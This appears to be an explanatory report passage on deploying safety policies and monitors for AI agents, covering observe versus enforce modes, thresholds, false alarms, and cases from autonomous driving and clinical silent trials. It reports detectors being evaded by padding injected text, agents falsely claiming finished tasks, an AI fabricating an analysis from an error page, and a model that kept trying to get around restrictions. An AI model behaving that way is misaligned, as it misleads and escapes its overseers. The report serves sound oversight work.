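Attacks often come in groups too. If the retailer's unsafe interactions arrive in bursts of 20, the average rate is the same, but the gaps between bursts are long, so the window has to last about a week instead of eight hours. Abbasi and colleagues accounted for related runs by resampling 117 groups of AgentDojo tasks, instead of individual runs, to calculate their intervals. A team can similarly count customers, documents or days as well as log lines.

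### Choosing a threshold from logged scores

For policies that use a classifier's score, AWS suggests starting in observe mode with a threshold such as 0.7 and adjusting it once the log holds enough scores. If the team has a test set of requests that people have labelled harmless or malicious, it can compare precision and recall at every threshold.

Precision measured on a test set is misleading unless the set has the same share of attacks as real traffic. Suppose a test set contains 500 malicious and 500 harmless requests. Its precision would be misleading unless half of real requests were also malicious.

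| Threshold | Malicious requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision in the test set | Precision at 1 in 10,000 | Alerts per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 475 | 50 | 90% | 0.09% | 10,009 |
| 0.7 | 450 | 10 | 98% | 0.45% | 2,009 |
| 0.9 | 350 | 1 | 99.7% | 3.4% | 207 |

A threshold of 0.7 would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day in production, although it seems a sensible compromise on the test set, where all three thresholds look good. The figures for 0.9 are uncertain because they rest on one flagged harmless request out of 500. The 95 percent interval for that rate corresponds to between 5 and about 1,100 false alarms a day.

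Adding more labelled harmless requests would help, but the log already contains many more harmless requests. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so the share of logged events above a threshold is a close upper limit on the false-alarm rate at that threshold. The team can estimate recall from the labelled attacks and the false-alarm rate from the log, then put both into the formula.

Traffic from elsewhere is a weaker substitute for a system's own traffic. Anthropic set the thresholds of two of its classifier systems so that each refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, the same systems refused 0.073 and 0.038 percent. Both rates were lower than on WildChat, but they could have been higher.

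Recall measured on labelled attacks also tends to overestimate recall on future ones. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each attack, one detector's recall fell from 77.1 to 3.3 percent. They did not test whether the longer attacks still worked on an agent.

For teams without a labelled set, AWS suggests reading samples from the high scores (for example 0.8 to 1.0), the ambiguous middle (0.4 to 0.7) and the low scores (0 to 0.2). A team that wants to estimate false alarm and miss rates for all its traffic also has to sample the gaps between these example ranges, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 0.8, especially if its provisional threshold is 0.7.

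The team also has to scale up each sample separately. Suppose 2,000 of the 99,800 unflagged interactions have middle scores and the rest have low scores. Reviewers read 500 from each group and find 10 unsafe interactions in the middle group and none in the low group. Scaling each sample separately gives an estimate of 40 missed cases, all in the middle group. Treating the 1,000 reviews as one random sample would give 998, about 25 times as many. Reviewing more interactions with middle scores finds missed cases faster, but most of the uncertainty remains in the low group, which could still contain nearly 600 missed cases by the rule of three.

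Before relying on such samples, the team should check that the log contains scores below the provisional threshold. AWS states in one place that the policy emits a score for every request, but elsewhere describes the metric as the score for a policy that matched. If the gateway records only matches, a threshold of 0.7 will leave no lower scores to sample. The team can avoid this in observe mode by starting with a very low threshold and raising it before enforcement.

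Some teams set the threshold by how many alerts their staff can read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) evaluates a detector for false successes, which are runs where an agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't. When the threshold is set to flag 10 percent of runs, the detector finds 72 percent of the false successes, and half of its alerts are correct. The strongest language-model judge in the comparison finds 13 percent at the same flag rate.

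Those figures imply that about 7 percent of the runs were false successes, so the retailer could not expect the same precision for events that happen once in 10,000 interactions. If its staff can read 200 alerts a day, it would set the alert threshold at the score that only 0.2 percent of interactions exceed. This works well for a log that people read, but it would be arbitrary for enforcement because the number of available reviewers is unrelated to how many customers the policy would wrongly block.

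A threshold can also stop working when the agent gets new tools. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds that caught 80 percent of the attacks in the training data, then hid the tools' names so that every tool looked unfamiliar. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19.2 to 65.7 percent. The rate for a second detector, which read the sequence of tool calls, rose from 4.5 to 73.7 percent. Hiding some names at random during training kept the second detector's rate between 5.3 and 7.0 percent.

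If a team responds to a sudden rise in alerts by raising the threshold until the number returns to normal, the detector may miss most attacks. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on fields of work that the detectors had not seen in training, using 200 unlabelled runs to restore the earlier alert rate. The recall of the detector that read sequences fell to between 12 and 27 percent. After adding tools, a team needs new labelled examples that use them.

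### The combined error rate of several checks

An agent's request often passes through several checks, any of which can block it. If k checks each have a false-alarm rate f and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a harmless request is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Ten teams could therefore each start enforcing a policy that meets its own false-alarm limit of 0.5 percent, and together the policies would block 4.9 percent of harmless requests.

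The same formula applies to one check that runs many times. If each customer conversation involves 20 tool calls and the check has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent per call, it will interrupt 9.5 percent of harmless conversations. A false-alarm rate that looks acceptable per call can therefore be far too high per conversation.

If the errors are not independent, the combined rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates. It is close to the highest single rate when the checks react to the same unusual requests.

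Checks can also work as a cascade, in which a second check examines only the requests the first has flagged, and the system blocks a request only if both flag it. This lowers the false-alarm rate but also recall. Suppose the retailer adds a second check that, like the first, has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.8 percent. If their errors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.14 percent and the combined recall is 81 percent. Precision rises from 0.24 percent to 5.3 percent. But if the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate is 1.9 percent and precision reaches only 0.4 percent.

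Anthropic's production system is a cascade whose first stage is a linear probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the model's internal activity as it generates text. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The system as a whole flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the escalated exchanges were flagged. A false-alarm rate of several percent was acceptable in the first stage because a false alarm there only sent the exchange to the second stage.

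Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less in how they scored jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. A second check is therefore likely to add more if it is of a different kind from the first.

The errors of real checks are rarely independent, so a team should measure the combined rate directly. It can run all the checks in observe mode on the same traffic, record whether the combined checks would have blocked each request, and count those decisions by request and by customer.

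## Weighing wrongly blocked users against harm let through

The retailer's policy raises 422 false alarms for every true alert, but it could still be worth enforcing if each true alert prevented very serious harm. In enforce mode, a false alarm denies a customer a service, such as a refund she is owed, while observe mode only records harm that the policy could have prevented.

Reducing one of these harms often increases the other. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used AI judges, which are models that grade the output of medical AI systems. A new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, according to one judge, but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A judge from another model family measured a safety gain of only 13.1 points. Even with a precise figure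 for the gain, the decision to use the prompt would still depend on how much worse a dangerous answer is than a missed diagnosis.

### The break-even point

Let H be the average harm from an unsafe action that goes ahead, and B the average harm from a wrongful block. As before, p is the base rate, s the recall and f the false-alarm rate.

Observing lets through the unsafe actions that the policy would have stopped, which costs an average of spH per interaction. Enforcing wrongly blocks some harmless interactions, which costs f(1 − p)B. Unsafe actions that the policy misses do the same damage in both modes, so they drop out of the comparison. Enforcing at once costs less when

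spH > f(1 − p)B

or, dividing both sides by spB, when

H/B > f(1 − p) / (sp)

With the retailer's figures, the right-hand side is 0.038 × 0.9999 / (0.9 × 0.0001), or about 422. The retailer should enforce immediately only if one unsafe action does more harm than about 422 wrongful blocks.

The break-even point depends heavily on its inputs. It would fall to 42 if 1 in 1,000 interactions were unsafe, or to 56 if the false-alarm rate were 0.5 percent instead of 3.8. Low recall raises it. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation in which AI judges, asked for a simple pass or fail, passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, so their recall was at most 11 percent. At 11 percent recall, and with the retailer's other figures, an unsafe action would have to be about 3,450 times as bad as a wrongful block for blocking to break even.

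Suppose each wrongful block costs the retailer $5 in staff time and lost sales. The next table compares the two modes over a 14-day observation window with 1.4 million interactions.

| | Observe | Enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions that go ahead | 140 | 14 |
| Harmless interactions blocked | 0 | About 53,200 |
| Total cost if an unsafe action costs $620 | $87,000 | $275,000 |
| Total cost if an unsafe action costs $10,000 | $1.4 million | $406,000 |

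Monitoring without blocking lets through 126 unsafe actions that blocking would have prevented, but it avoids about 53,000 wrongful blocks. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the typical unsafe action is a fraudulent $620 refund, but not if it costs $10,000.

The length of the window does not appear in the inequality, so a policy that isn't worth enforcing today won't be worth enforcing in two weeks unless the team has improved it or learned that its estimates were wrong. With H at $620 and B at $5, enforcement becomes worthwhile when the false-alarm rate falls below about 1.1 percent, which gives the team a target.

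Harm that staff can undo should not count towards H. If they read the log every day and recover half of the stolen refunds, the average harm is $310 plus the cost of their time.

### When the average misleads

The average harm recorded in a short monitoring window can be too low because the window misses rare, very expensive actions. Suppose 999 in 1,000 unsafe actions cost $620 each, but the other exposes the whole customer database and costs $5 million. The average harm is then about $5,600, well above the break-even of $2,111 (422 wrongful blocks at $5 each), so the retailer should enforce. But a 14-day window has only 126 preventable unsafe actions, and there is an 88 percent chance that none of them exposes the database. The logged average would then be $620, which would wrongly support not enforcing.

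For some harms, no one can justify an upper limit on the damage, and for others, such as a death, no amount of money would be acceptable to the people affected. In those cases the team has to ask what the worst plausible action is and whether anyone could reverse it. The same questions apply to wrongful blocks, since a pharmacy's agent that refuses a genuine request for insulin may do more damage than most of the misuse its policy prevents.

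The inequality also adds up losses across different people, so it treats a $5 loss for each of 422 customers as equal to a $2,111 loss for one fraud victim, who may be unable to afford it. The 53,000 wrongful blocks may also be unevenly distributed. If the policy reacts to unusual phrasing, many of them could fall on the same few thousand customers who write in a second language, and some of those customers might be unable to use the service at all. Counting blocks per customer would show whether this is happening.

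The team rarely knows p at the start. Suppose each unsafe action costs the retailer $620, and the retailer thinks p could be either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Enforcing for 14 days costs about $188,000 more than observing if the lower figure is right, and about $515,000 less if the higher one is. The retailer should enforce if it puts the chance of the higher figure above about 27 percent.

The team can also find out quickly which base rate is closer. A thousand alerts would contain about 2 true ones at the lower rate and 23 at the higher one. The policy raises more than a thousand alerts a day, and reading a thousand takes about 17 hours at a minute each. A team this unsure should read them on the first day instead of waiting for the window to close.

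### The Tempe crash

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added a delay to the car's emergency braking software because of false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the delay worked.

Uber's engineers were concerned that the car would make extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that did not exist, so the software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

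If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after the second had passed, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

On the evening of 18 March, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
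|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing, and each change discards her earlier positions, so the software fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking, without alerting the operator |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
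| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Uber's procedures told operators to watch the road, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. Training covered the system's limitations and pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. But the operator got no signal when suppression began, and the alert came a fifth of a second before impact. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the crash. The NTSB identified her distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

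The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were also off, because their radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Removing only the one-second delay would probably have helped much less. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that braked within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. With the higher limit on changes in deceleration that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties.

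The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It criticises combining suppression with a decision not to brake when braking could only lessen an impact, because together they left fewer layers of protection. Needless hard braking can also be dangerous. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the figures don't show how many followed a false alarm.

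The weak point was that Uber avoided false alarms by relying on operators to respond to real emergencies, when it had reason to doubt that they would. Between April 2017 and February 2018, occasional checks of the in-car video had found 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use. In autumn 2017 Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. The NTSB adds that people are poor at monitoring automation, and worse when it seldom fails. The test programme got much of the benefit of fewer false alarms by putting at risk a pedestrian who had no say.

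After the fatal crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in steps, tested the effect, and then removed the period altogether. The company reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. That result is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph, but Uber could have run the same kind of test before the crash.

### What to block from the first day

The case for immediate enforcement is strongest when the harm could be irreversible or very large and a wrongful block does little damage. It is also strong when a rule is exact enough that false alarms are rare. For example, a rule that rejects packages whose hash matches a known malicious version has a false-alarm rate near zero. Its break-even point is therefore also near zero, and a team would learn almost nothing by observing the rule before enforcing it.

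Applied to the retailer, these conditions might lead to the following starting modes.

| Action the policy would stop | Harm if the action is unsafe | Cost of a wrongful block | Starting mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund slightly above the usual limit | A few hundred dollars, partly recoverable | A customer waits for staff | Observe |
| Reply that a scanner considers rude | An annoyed customer | A customer gets no answer | Observe |
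| Refund of $3,000 to a new bank account | Money that is hard to recover | A day's wait | Human approval |
| Export of customer records to an unknown address | A leak nobody can undo | An employee sends the file another way | Enforce |
| Deletion of the order database | Possibly permanent loss | An engineer does it by hand | Enforce |
| Installation of a known malicious package | Stolen passwords and keys | Almost none | Enforce |

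The team should write separate policies for these actions, so that each can start in its own mode.

Abou Mrad and colleagues regard a check that blocks an output as an intervention that can itself harm patients. The evidence required for it should increase with the plausible harm, the number of patients and decisions it affects, and the difficulty of reversing it, and should also depend on how closely clinicians oversee it. A narrow, low-risk change may need only a blinded comparison on existing cases and a monitored rollout, but a broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse needs a prospective test in the intended workflow.

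This is compatible with immediate blocking where the stakes are highest, if the risk that has to be justified is the risk of the block itself. Refusing to let an agent delete a database is a narrow block that an engineer can reverse in a minute. Withholding every medical answer that a classifier flags affects many patients, some of whom may never learn that they missed useful advice.

Some actions are dangerous both to allow and to block. If a hospital's AI agent could change the dose of a drug, making a wrong change might kill a patient, and so might blocking a correct change. Until the hospital has tested its safety policy, it should leave dose changes to clinicians.

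### Middle courses

A team can ask a person to approve an action instead of blocking it or only recording it. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends this as the stage after a silent evaluation, in which the system runs on live cases without affecting them. A pilot should have explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback before full deployment.

Requiring approval makes legitimate users wait instead of wrongly blocking them, which is less harmful, but it needs staff. At two minutes each, reviewing the retailer's 3,800 daily alerts would take 127 hours, or 16 people working full time. If 2 percent of the alerts concern refunds above $1,000, reviewing just those would take about two and a half hours.

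The quality of the review matters as much as its cost. With one true alert in 420, an approver could work for days without seeing an unsafe request and start to approve everything, the kind of complacency the NTSB describes. The team can measure this by adding invented unsafe requests to the queue and counting how many the approvers reject. It also has to decide what happens when no approver is available, and a large refund request should wait until one is.

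Delaying a flagged action doesn't require anyone to approve it. If the retailer pays flagged refunds the next morning, staff have a day to cancel the fraudulent ones, starting with the largest, and honest customers get their money a day late. Delays suit payments, bulk emails and deletions, where a day's wait rarely matters, but not live conversations.

Masking removes the dangerous part of a response and lets the rest through. If a tool returns a customer's record with a full card number, the gateway can hide all but the last four digits. A false alarm then causes little disruption, because the agent can still answer most questions. But masking protects only the data that the gateway recognises, and it does not stop a harmful action such as a payment.

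Spending limits cap H. Suppose the retailer allows at most $50,000 a day in refunds to bank accounts that the customer has not used before. It can then lose at most $700,000 through such refunds in a 14-day window. A limit on each account alone would not cap the total, because a thief could spread the money over many accounts. But once fraudsters have used up the day's total, honest customers have to wait for their refunds.

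The retailer can avoid the harm entirely by sending copies of real refund requests to an agent connected to a test payment account, then checking what the agent attempts and what the policy would block. This is the safest way to study actions that are too dangerous to observe in production. The results are less reliable for long conversations, because the copied messages don't change in response to the agent's replies, as a real customer's would.

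### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have a form of observe mode called a silent trial, in which an AI system makes predictions about current patients but the clinicians treating them don't see the results. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" as other names for it. They regard the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in medical AI.

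A 2026 review in *Nature Health*, led by researchers at Adelaide University, found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running silent trials in pathology. As far as STEP's developers know, only one of these evaluations, their own, tested a model that reads ordinary stained tissue slides.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers ran the trials in widely varying ways. Some measured things of no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, also found that methods still vary and nobody has standardised them.

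In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) show what a silent trial can prevent. Their model reads ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney and predicts which infants have an obstruction that will need surgery. The aim was to spare the others painful tests and radiation. Because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful, the team chose a threshold meant to catch 90 percent of these obstructions.

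The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original data, but it fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial from August to December 2020. The model flagged all 523 kidneys, although 387 had no obstruction. If clinicians had relied on it, all of those infants would have had further tests. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting them raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The researchers had first suspected differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected, but correcting for those hardly helped.

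In a second silent trial, the retrained model caught 97 percent of obstructed kidneys and wrongly flagged 46 percent of the others. About 1 in 10 kidneys was obstructed, so it raised roughly four false alarms for every true alert. By the inequality above, acting on an alert is worthwhile if missing an obstruction is more than four times as bad as testing an infant needlessly. The false-alarm rate was higher for infants with swelling on the left (52 percent) than for those with swelling on the right (40 percent).

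### Whether staff must act on a hidden warning

Kwong and colleagues call the silent trial a minimal-risk environment, and Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the Adelaide review, calls such trials low-risk. This is true only of the model's mistakes, which can't affect patients if nobody sees them. Some hidden warnings will be correct, and if the model flags a tumour that the radiologist has overlooked, hiding the warning leaves the patient untreated.

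*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in the UK's National Health Service in which researchers hid the AI's findings from clinicians and reviewed them only afterwards. The paper presents not intervening as a safety measure, because hidden findings could not delay care or lead clinicians to trust the AI too much. The researchers also anonymised all the data. Unless someone kept a way to re-identify patients, a reviewer who found a missed cancer could not have told the patient.

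The research ethics literature has arguments on both sides, though most of it concerns research in general. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* describes Franklin Miller and his collaborators' case against a duty to treat. They argued that an activity's goal determines its ethical standards. A physician aims at the best care for one patient, while a researcher aims at knowledge that will help future patients. Because these goals can conflict, they concluded that researchers have no therapeutic obligation to the people they study.

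On the opposing view, a physician who does research remains a physician. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* explains that a trial may begin only under clinical equipoise, when experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better. Equipoise alone does not satisfy the physician's duty of care to each participant, which also depends on clinical judgement. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020) discuss a case closer to AI in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*. They write that researchers who use phones and machine learning to track psychiatric patients have duties that include monitoring adverse events and intervening accordingly.

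At the start of a silent trial, the case for withholding the model's warnings from clinicians is fairly strong, because nobody knows whether the warnings are any good and bad ones can do harm. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. In the first kidney trial, the warnings contained no information. As evidence accumulates that a model is usually right, experts have less reason to disagree about using it, and withholding its warnings becomes harder to justify.

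The severity of the finding matters too. A collapsed lung can kill within hours, and a second radiologist can check the image in a minute. Even if most such warnings were false, checking them would do far less harm than missing a real one. A trial could therefore list in advance the few findings that are too urgent to withhold, and send those images to an independent clinician. Researchers should record the treating clinician's first reading before then, so that they can still compare it with the model's output. Abou Mrad and colleagues would no longer count this as pure observation, because the model now influences which cases a clinician reviews. Researchers would have to report those patients separately.

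Companies that monitor an AI agent have a weaker case for keeping the results from staff than researchers running a silent medical trial. Patients in a silent trial still receive ordinary care from clinicians who are looking for the same disease. When the retailer's gateway logs a suspicious transfer and lets it through, nobody else may be checking that transfer. The retailer also need not hide the log from its staff, because they can freeze a stolen payment afterwards without changing the logged policy decision.

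## Moving a policy from observing to enforcing

The furniture shop's $500 refund limit has now run in observe mode for six weeks. Before enforcing it, the team has to decide whether the log justifies doing so, and prepare for effects that could not appear in the log because every refund went through.

### Criteria, review and repair

Before the observation period began, the shop decided how many false alarms it would accept. A policy that never flags anything would meet that criterion, so the shop needs a few more criteria.

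| Criterion, written before anyone reads the log | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| At most 7 false alarms in 13,800 refund calls | Refusing too many honest customers |
| The policy flags all 20 planted test refunds above the limit | Promoting a policy that doesn't work |
| An incomplete evaluation counts as a false alarm until someone has checked it | Gaps in the log that look like good results |
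| A named person has read every would-be block | Deciding on totals alone |
| An operator has switched the policy on and off again on a test gateway | Learning during an emergency that the way back is broken |

Suppose the log holds 360 would-be blocks. At two minutes each, one person can read them in 12 hours. She finds that 24 of the refunds were improper and 336 were fine, so the policy fails by a wide margin. Of the 336 false alarms, 290 were refunds where a manager had approved the sum, 41 were for customers returning two items at once, and 5 had no common cause. The team therefore exempts refunds that carry a manager's approval number and applies the limit to each item separately.

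An exemption can also let unsafe actions through, as happened when Kekatos and colleagues narrowed their payment rule. The team should first run the 24 improper refunds through the changed policy. If 3 of them carried an approval number that a manager should never have issued, the policy now catches 21 of the 24, and the shop has to decide whether that is acceptable.

On the old log, the changed policy raises only 5 false alarms. That result is biased in the policy's favor, because the team wrote the exemptions while looking at those same refunds. The team needs to observe the changed policy on new traffic in a new observation window.

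A team can easily skip that second window by accident. In AWS's example, a policy observes traffic with a threshold of 0.7, and the command that switches it to enforcing also lowers the threshold to 0.65. The enforced policy blocks requests with scores between 0.65 and 0.7, which the count of decision flips never included. It is safer to change the threshold first, observe again, and then change only the mode.

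The team should also promote one policy at a time. If complaints rise after two promotions on the same day, nobody can tell which policy caused them.

### A promotion under rules fixed in advance

The people who decide whether to start enforcing a policy have usually built it and want to see it used. Fear of noisy alerts can also make them just as irrationally reluctant to enforce it. As a remedy, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) borrows pre-registration from experimental science, where researchers commit to their rules of analysis before they see the data.

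Wu runs an AI agent system that produces daily digests and analyses. An earlier study of the system found that a person reading the output discovered about 70 percent of its silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. In the most dangerous failures, the system turned an internal error into fluent, believable text. In one case, it turned an error page into an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis".

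The observer Wu built to catch such text runs every morning. Five fixed rules check for signs of past failures, such as error codes inside an article. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text, and the software discards any evidence the model cites that does not appear word for word in the text. In observe mode, the observer's verdicts go into a separate part of the daily report. In enforce mode, they lower a quality score and alert a person. Neither mode blocks anything, so a wrong verdict does less damage than a refused refund does in the shop.

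Wu set three criteria before reading the observe-mode data:

1. No systematic pattern of false alarms remains unrepaired.
2. The observer has produced at least one confirmed true alert, or the window has passed without any alerts.
3. Days without alerts cost almost no calls to a language model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 June | On the first production run, the observer raises a false alarm, and Wu repairs the rule |
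| 30 June to 25 July | 26 days in observe mode pass without a verdict |
| 24 July | Wu checks the three criteria and decides to enforce |
| 25 July | The switch to enforce mode goes live, after that day's run |
| 26 July | The first enforced run takes place, but the analysis rules exclude it |
| 27 July to 7 August | 12 enforced days pass without a verdict |

The false alarm came from a rule against repeated filler text, which fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. In enforce mode, the alarm would have returned every day and buried real alerts. Wu changed the rule to ignore repeated ratings but still fire on repeated descriptive sentences, then reran the offline tests. All 26 quiet days came after this change.

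Whether a quiet window justifies promotion is debatable. Wu argues that a team waiting for a true alert may wait forever, that a detector without false alarms adds no noise, and that one setting reverses the change. This argument is reasonable for an alert that a person reads. But an observer that had stopped working would also have met all three promotion criteria, since it would have raised no false alarms, produced no verdicts and cost nothing.

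### What the tests and the quiet days established

Evidence that the observer worked had to come from the offline tests. The five rules caught 6 of 6 texts from known failures and flagged none of 4 legitimate texts. For each of the six failures, Wu then disabled the one rule meant to catch it. Every time, the text passed as clean, which showed that the disabled rule was the one that had caught it. Wu took this precaution because of an earlier discovery that 67 of the system's checks had been running empty commands for months.

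The rules also missed all 4 texts with new kinds of fabrication, such as an invented conference acceptance. Wu wrote the rules from past failures, so the score of 6 out of 6 shows that they recognise those failures but is little evidence that they would catch new ones. The rules raised no false alarms on the 4 legitimate texts, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53 percent.

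Of 24 labelled past incidents, 3 were fully visible to the observer and 5 were partly visible. The other 16 were not visible at all because they left no text for a user to read. In one of them, for example, a gateway had died.

The observer flagged nothing in the 12 enforced days, so its precision was zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The analysis rules required Wu to report it that way, although "no false positives" would have sounded better. Twelve days without an alert are too few to rule out, at 95 percent confidence, an observer that flags something on one day in five.

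Wu concludes that the switch was safe, whether or not it was useful. Even that claim is narrow, because no verdict occurred in production to test whether one would lower the score and alert someone.

A postscript from October reports 56 more enforced days without a verdict. The system still had faults in that time. In August, Wu noticed that one analysis had invented a credibility label and overrated a social-media source, the kind of failure the observer was meant to catch. Wu added a sixth rule in response the same day.

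### The switch that was not connected

Shortly before promotion, Wu checked how the observer received its mode setting and found that the program that started the observer never loaded the file containing it. Observe mode had seemed to work only because it was the default, so changing the setting to enforce would have had no effect.

While collecting the data for the decision, Wu also found that the system's own software tests had been writing fake failures into the production record about three times a day for roughly two months. An analysis of that record would have counted them as real.

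Wu repaired both faults and switched to enforce mode, but at first this changed nothing because the program added the observer's verdicts to its list only after writing the scoring request for the language model. The daily report labeled the verdicts as affecting the score, but the scores were the same as in observe mode. A code audit found the fault on the first enforced day. If Wu had relied on that label, the 12 quiet days would have looked the same even with the fault still in place.

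The study covers one system, and the system's builders also evaluated it. Claude helped write the observer and the incident reports and drafted the paper, and no independent person labelled the past incidents. Those incidents had also led to repairs, which may have made such failures rarer by the time the observer ran. According to the abstract, the analysis rules were frozen before the enforced window opened, but the date given in the paper is 31 July, five days after the first enforced run. Wu had not yet read the data, so the rules still constrained the analysis, though less strongly. The code and records are public, and anyone can repeat the offline tests.

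The study's check of the switch is probably the most useful part for other teams, because it revealed a fault that no amount of observation would have.

### What the log cannot predict

In observe mode, the shop's agent is not told that the policy would have denied its $620 refund. Under enforcement, it gets an error. It could then pass the request to staff, retry the call, tell the customer that no refund is possible, or issue two $310 refunds, each below the limit. The observe-mode log shows none of these reactions, and it includes some later would-be blocks that would not have happened under enforcement. The log is a fair forecast up to the first denial, since Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable change in forbidden attempts under enforcement.

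Under enforcement, a single denial can stop everything that follows. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents software that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, describes a retail rule that blocked certain tools until the agent had verified the customer's identity. The rule also blocked the two tools the agent needed for that verification, which look up a customer by email or by name and postcode. If a conversation involves 20 tool calls, an observe-mode log might show one would-be block at the start and 19 allowed calls, a rate of 5 percent. With the rule enforced, no customer would get past the first step. The software found the contradiction before deployment and removed the lookup tools from the rule.

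Agents often repeat a denied call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks under each of three conditions: no guard, a guard that reported only that the call had not run, and a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
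| Distinct actions behind them | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later went through properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When a denial came without an explanation, the models made about 1.6 blocked calls for each action they were trying to take. A team that expects one denial for each would-be block it counted while observing will therefore see more than it planned for. Few denied actions later went through, but many of them were rightly blocked. Explaining the denial reduced repeated calls, and the remaining drop in completed tasks, 1.8 points, was not statistically significant.

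Other tests had more favourable results. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports denials in 68 of 600 simulated airline tasks and 131 of 1,368 retail tasks. The agent still succeeded in 76.5 percent of the affected airline tasks and 82.4 percent of the retail ones. Many denials occurred because the agent had skipped a step that it could still take, such as asking the customer to confirm. The figures don't show how many tasks failed because of the denials, since some would have failed anyway.

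The results from real work are similar. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can send actions that would reach outside its restricted workspace to a separate agent for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a denial, Codex finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need review and 7 are denied. Codex finds a safe alternative in 4 of those cases and asks the user in the other 3.

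Some agents keep retrying a rejected action instead of giving up or finding another way. In one run in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.6 submitted the same rejected PIN 18 times, until the task reached its ten-minute limit. The customer had only asked about an order's status, which the agent had already retrieved. These rejections came from a login check, but a safety policy could cause the same loop.

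OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more worrying form of persistence in an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around it. Such a model may respond to a denial with a series of new attempts, each acceptable on its own. An observe-mode log contains none of these attempts because observe mode blocks nothing. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it.

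### When repeated denials end the task

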